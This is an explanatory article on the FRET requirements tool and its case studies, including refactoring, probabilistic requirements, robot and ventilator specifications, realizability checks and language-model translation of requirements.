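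By April 2025, MU-FRET had three of its four planned refactorings. Besides Extract Requirement, it had Inline Requirement, which merges an extracted requirement back into the others, and Rename Requirement. Renaming matters for traceability because the original FRET doesn't update child requirements when a user renames their parent, so they keep pointing to a name that no longer exists. The fourth refactoring, Move Definition, was still in development, and only Extract Requirement had the NuSMV check. Monahan's slides from July 2025 list the same three refactorings.

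FRET still has to translate refactored requirements into contracts. Farrell and colleagues point out that the simplest way is to put the fragments back into each requirement before generating the contract. But then anyone who edits the contracts by hand has to deal with the same repetition that refactoring removed from the requirements. They would prefer to keep the fragments as separate guarantees, but left the details to future work.

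VALU3S's *Modular Formal Requirements-Driven Verification* page warns that some requirements can't be refactored effectively. Sheridan expects refactoring to help most while requirements are still changing, and suspects that many finished case studies are too "clean" to benefit much. He planned to try it on the engine, the ventilator and a tilt-rotor drone. The need for refactoring also arises in *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of a robot that helps people dress, where five requirements repeat the same failure-recovery behaviour. The team had to edit them repeatedly while clearing up ambiguities, and left trying MU-FRET to future work.

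## Does the method carry over to robots and other safety-critical systems?

The engine study only partly tested the method, because it reported no verification results and the company that wrote the English requirements was available throughout to explain them. Farrell's other studies with FRET differ on both points. Farrell and colleagues compare three of them with the engine study in their 2025 overview, and the study of the dressing robot followed in November 2026.

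| System | Source of the requirements | Written in FRETISH | Most common timings | Checked with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rover | The researchers' hazard analysis | 28 of 28 | Eventually (13), always (13) | Kind2 and Rodin |
| Debris-grasping arm | A model of an almost finished system | 20 of 20 | Eventually (17), always (3) | Dafny and runtime monitors |
| Lung ventilator | A published specification | 121 of 142 | Next (50), always (34) | Rodin |
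| Dressing robot | An earlier hazard analysis | All 146, as 117 distinct requirements | Immediately (44), before (38) | Realizability checks only |

### Two robots that reached verification

The rover study came before the engine study and got further. The rover drives over a grid map to inspect places that are hotter than expected, and it has to avoid obstacles and recharge in time. Farrell and her co-authors began with a hazard analysis of its components, such as the vision system, the route planner and the battery monitor. They did this in AdvoCATE, a tool for building assurance cases, which include safety cases. They derived the requirements from the hazards and could then use the verification results as evidence in the rover's assurance case.

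FRET turned the requirements into contracts and Kind2 checked them against a model of the rover, though seven of the 28 requirements needed quantifiers such as "for every", which the researchers had to add by hand. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2024) report in *FRETting and Formal Modelling* that Kind2 timed out on properties of the planner. They therefore built a small Event-B model of the planner and of the component that picks the shortest plan, and used it mainly for requirements about obstacle-free routes. The model includes six requirements, two as invariants and four as axioms. Event-B accepts axioms without proof, so the model describes a planner that meets those four requirements but doesn't show whether the rover's own planner does.

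The arm is meant to capture spent rocket stages in orbit. When the researchers arrived, its developers had almost finished it but had no detailed requirements to verify. The researchers first modelled the system's architecture, which led to some reorganization of the software, and then wrote 20 requirements for its components. They rewrote the Python algorithm in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that each part of a program meets its specification. The proofs apply only to the Dafny version, so to get closer to the real arm, the team also wrote runtime monitors and ran them in simulation and on a physical test bed.

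The monitors exposed mistakes in the requirements, which the team corrected. The requirements had already been through FRET, so this is some of the best evidence in these studies for also checking requirements on a running system. The overview doesn't describe the mistakes, however. It also lists 17 of the 20 requirements with either no timing or "eventually", and no monitor can detect partway through a run that such a requirement has failed. The team built the monitors by hand, so it could have made them check stricter conditions than the ones listed.

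Proving the arm's actual code correct would be harder. The researchers set one step of the algorithm as a challenge at the 2022 VerifyThis competition. That step thins out a cloud of 3D points before the arm chooses a grasp. The challenge had five tasks, and the best three teams scored two out of five, mostly for showing that the code used memory safely and terminated. Nobody proved that the thinned cloud was a correct version of the original.

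### A specification with nobody to explain it

The ventilator was a shared exercise for the ABZ 2024 conference and the first medical device on which FRET was used. Farrell and colleagues had the published specification but no domain expert, so they filled gaps from general guidance on how ventilators work.

Farrell and her colleagues could not formalize 21 of the 142 requirements they attempted. Many of these describe what the ventilator is for. One limits its use to patients who need ventilation and weigh over 40 kilograms, but the ventilator cannot weigh patients or determine whether they need ventilation. Another stops in the middle of a sentence.

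Formalizing the rest revealed gaps. One requirement lets a clinician start a lung-expanding procedure by pressing a button, apparently at once, while another allows it to start only at the end of a breath in. A third forbids ventilation after a failed self-test and never lifts the ban, so the researchers added "until off". The team could ask the company about such problems in the engine study, but here the researchers had to choose an answer, and the study can't show whether they chose correctly.

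At least one requirement's timing looks wrong by FRET's own definitions. Judging by the Event-B model, the ventilator may resume with the last patient's settings only if it has been off for 15 minutes or less. The FRETISH version is *when off System shall after 15 minutes satisfy !resumeVentilation*, where "!" means "not". But "after" also requires the response to be false until then, so resumeVentilation has to be true for the whole 15 minutes. Elsewhere in the set, that variable means that the user has selected the option, so the requirement wrongly includes a selection the user may never have made. The researchers wrote the Event-B model from their understanding of the English and the FRETISH, so it has the sensible rule, a time limit in a guard, whereas a tool that worked from the formula would have copied the mistake.

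Rodin produced 79 automatic proofs for a model of the ventilator that covers only about 30 of the requirements, and just four of those became invariants. Others hold by construction. For example, the researchers copied the permitted mode changes from a diagram in the specification, so there was nothing to prove. The specification has two such diagrams that disagree, so the researchers had to choose between them.

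The work on the tilt-rotor drone was more like the engine case, in that new information arrived along the way. In *Sharper Specs for Smarter Drones*, Sheridan, Becker and colleagues (2025) went through four versions of the requirements for ProVANT Emergentia, a research project that is developing the aircraft. They wanted formulas for runtime verification, which they had not yet done when they published. They also found some requirements difficult to formalize and suggested improvements to FRET.

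### Requirements with probabilities

A FRETISH requirement without probabilities is either met or violated, which suits a mode change. But a camera used to detect other aircraft on a runway will sometimes miss one, and a neural network that interprets the images may fail on scenes unlike its training data. No real system meets the requirement "always detects", and "eventually detects" is too weak to be useful. Mavridou and colleagues therefore added an optional probability field to FRETISH, as in "with probability > 0.99".

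FRET translates these sentences into PCTL*, a temporal logic with an operator P for probabilities. Unlike the LTL operators, P covers all the ways a run could continue. "P≥0.9 [eventually B]" is true at a time point if the probability that B eventually happens from there is at least 90 percent.

The developers had to decide where in the sentence the probability should go. Take "if A, then with probability at least 0.9 eventually B", and suppose the duty applies whenever A holds. There were three candidates:

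1. **At the start of the sentence: P≥0.9 [always (A implies eventually B)].** The probability covers the whole requirement. If A occurs in only 5 percent of runs and B never follows, the other 95 percent satisfy the requirement trivially, so a system that always fails when it matters would pass.
2. **Just before the response: always (A implies eventually P≥0.9 [B]).** At any one time point B is simply true or false, so its probability there is 1 or 0. The 0.9 does nothing.
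3. **Just before the timing: always (A implies P≥0.9 [eventually B]).** Each time A holds, B must follow in at least 90 percent of the futures from that point.

They chose the third. The bound applies to each occasion separately, which users need to remember when they choose a probability. A system that responds with probability exactly 0.9 on each of ten independent occasions has only about a 35 percent chance of responding on all ten.

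Mavridou and colleagues say the number of template keys grew from 160 to 560 because they added 80 keys for "whenever" in ordinary requirements and 320 for probabilistic requirements. But the options they list (8 scopes, 3 kinds of condition, 10 timings, and with or without a probability) give only 480 combinations, and they don't explain the difference.

The developers proved that the translation always finishes and produces a well-formed PCTL* formula, meaning one that obeys the grammar of the logic. A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, so they also generated over 7,000 small random models in which each step has a known probability. They used the model checker PRISM to evaluate the formulas on these models and compared its answers with those of a separate program based on FRET's definitions.

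The tests caught a subtle error in the "in" scope, where an early formula required nothing if the mode never ended. But the tests are not exhaustive. The published procedure also compares the probability of each single path with the bound, whereas PCTL* uses the total probability of all paths that satisfy the formula. The paper doesn't explain how the two fit together. The evidence for these formulas is therefore weaker than the PVS proof by Conrad and colleagues for FRET's ordinary backward-looking formulas.

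To test whether the extended FRETISH was expressive enough, the developers collected 391 requirements from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation case, leaving out any that PCTL* itself can't express. They could write 334 of them, or 85 percent, in the language. Most of the 57 failures came from limits of the original FRETISH, which can't express, for example, that something happens between 0.5 and 2 time units from now. The 334 requirements use only 43 of the 560 keys, and five keys cover 70 percent of those requirements.

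In the aviation case, RTX, the parent company of Farrell's engine partner Collins Aerospace, supplied 21 requirements for a system that combines ordinary sensors with learned ones during taxiing, take-off and landing. In one requirement, if something enters the runway during automatic take-off, the system must detect it at the next time point with probability above 0.99. All 21 could be written in FRETISH, after about 30 hours of discussion over several months. One requirement has "0.99%" in English but 0.9999 in FRETISH, which shows how important such discussions can be. RTX's engineers, who know formal logic, were positive about the tool but warned that beginners can't rely on intuition for conditions and modes. One of the paper's authors works at RTX.

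RTX used the formulas to analyse its own PRISM model, but the paper gives no results. Such an analysis also depends on the probabilities in the model. If they overstate how often the neural network recognizes an obstacle, PRISM can show that a requirement is met when the real system would violate it on the runway.

Another approach is to specify a contract for the learned component. *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* uses FRET templates to derive contracts in a logic for systems that combine software with physical motion. Researchers can then prove properties of the whole system if they assume its learned parts satisfy their contracts. They can also use the contracts to enforce safe actions while the system runs.

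### A robot that helps people dress

The dressing robot raises most of these difficulties at once. It finds a garment, approaches the user and guides an arm into the sleeve, so it touches a person who may move or change their mind. Its 146 requirements came from an analysis of what the user and the robot could each do wrong. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Farrell and three colleagues at Manchester translated all of them into FRETISH over ten weeks. An expert on the robot and an expert on FRET checked every translation.

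The count went from 146 to 117 because the team merged requirements that were the same and split others that contained several duties. One hazard entry about a user in the robot's path became three requirements: pause and remind the user to keep still, warn a user who leaves the robot's range, and provide an emergency stop. The first matched a requirement from a different stage of dressing, so the team counted the two as one but kept both records to let readers trace the requirement to both hazards.

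Merging requirements can also lose part of their meaning. One English requirement has the robot listen for speech while it is giving audio feedback, and another has it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which requires the feedback to stop once the robot detects speech, so a robot that never listens would satisfy it.

The team spent about ten hours with the robot expert on unclear requirements. "Timely" became 30 seconds in some requirements and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. The numbers came from the expert's experience with laboratory dressing experiments. FRET can show that "timely" needs a number, but someone who knows the task has to judge whether 30 seconds is safe. The team didn't record how many points needed clarification or how much the answers changed.

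The timings are much tighter than in the earlier studies. "Immediately" and "before" account for 82 of the 117 requirements, and only seven mean "eventually". But in the logic, "immediately" means at the same time point, so using it doesn't establish that the physical arm stops without delay.

The accuracy requirement seems to contain a mistake. It reads *whenever potential_robot_user_collision Robot shall with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected*. With "immediately", the probability applies only to whether collision_detected is true at that same time point, which is the problem that led FRET's developers to reject the second position in the list above. By the definition of PCTL*, the 0.9 has no effect and the robot must detect every potential collision. The aviation requirement avoids this because it requires detection at the next time point, where detection may or may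 not occur.

### What the realizability checks found

To check realizability, FRET splits the requirements into connected groups and passes them to Kind2. The team ran the check separately for each of six categories, such as safety or communication, so the check would have missed any conflict between requirements in different categories.

In the safety category, Kind2 crashed on one group, timed out on two and found four that could fail at the first time point. Three other categories had similar failures. The team concluded that the requirements omit assumptions about the robot's initial state, and left the problem to future work.

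The check also found a conflict in the communication category:

- If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately.
- If a spoken command is incomplete or background noise is too loud, the robot must use several modes of communication before it confirms the command.

When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the first rule requires the robot to confirm it immediately, while the second forbids confirmation until the robot has used the other modes. The team proposed changing the first rule so that ambiguity or risk also requires the robot to use several modes before confirmation. They repeated the check but did not report whether the change worked. A robot that never confirms the command would satisfy the revised rule under FRET's definition of "before", so the revision may remove the conflict by dropping the original duty to confirm.

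Realizability checking ignores probabilities. The two rules about speech and noise had a probability bound of more than 0.9, which the tool dropped. Their conflict is real anyway, since immediate confirmation leaves no chance of using other modes first. In other sets, dropping the bounds could create a false conflict. For example, two requirements that each need to hold in only half of all futures may be compatible, but conflict once the tool treats both as certain. Dropping an upper bound is worse, because "with probability at most 0.01 eventually collision" then requires a collision.

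### Can language models write the requirements?

The work took ten hours with one expert and 30 with another company, which makes automation attractive. In one of their projects, Mavridou and colleagues found that language models translated requirements into temporal logic more accurately when they wrote FRETISH first than when they translated directly. They give no figures for that project and don't name the models. They cite gains of 18 to 43 percent from *InterTrans*, another study that used an intermediate step, but that study was about translating program code.

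FRETISH should help because FRET translates it by fixed rules, so the model's mistakes are confined to a sentence that an engineer can read, simulate and check for conflicts. The engineer still has to understand what the sentence means, and two experts seem to have missed the meaning of the dressing robot's collision requirement.
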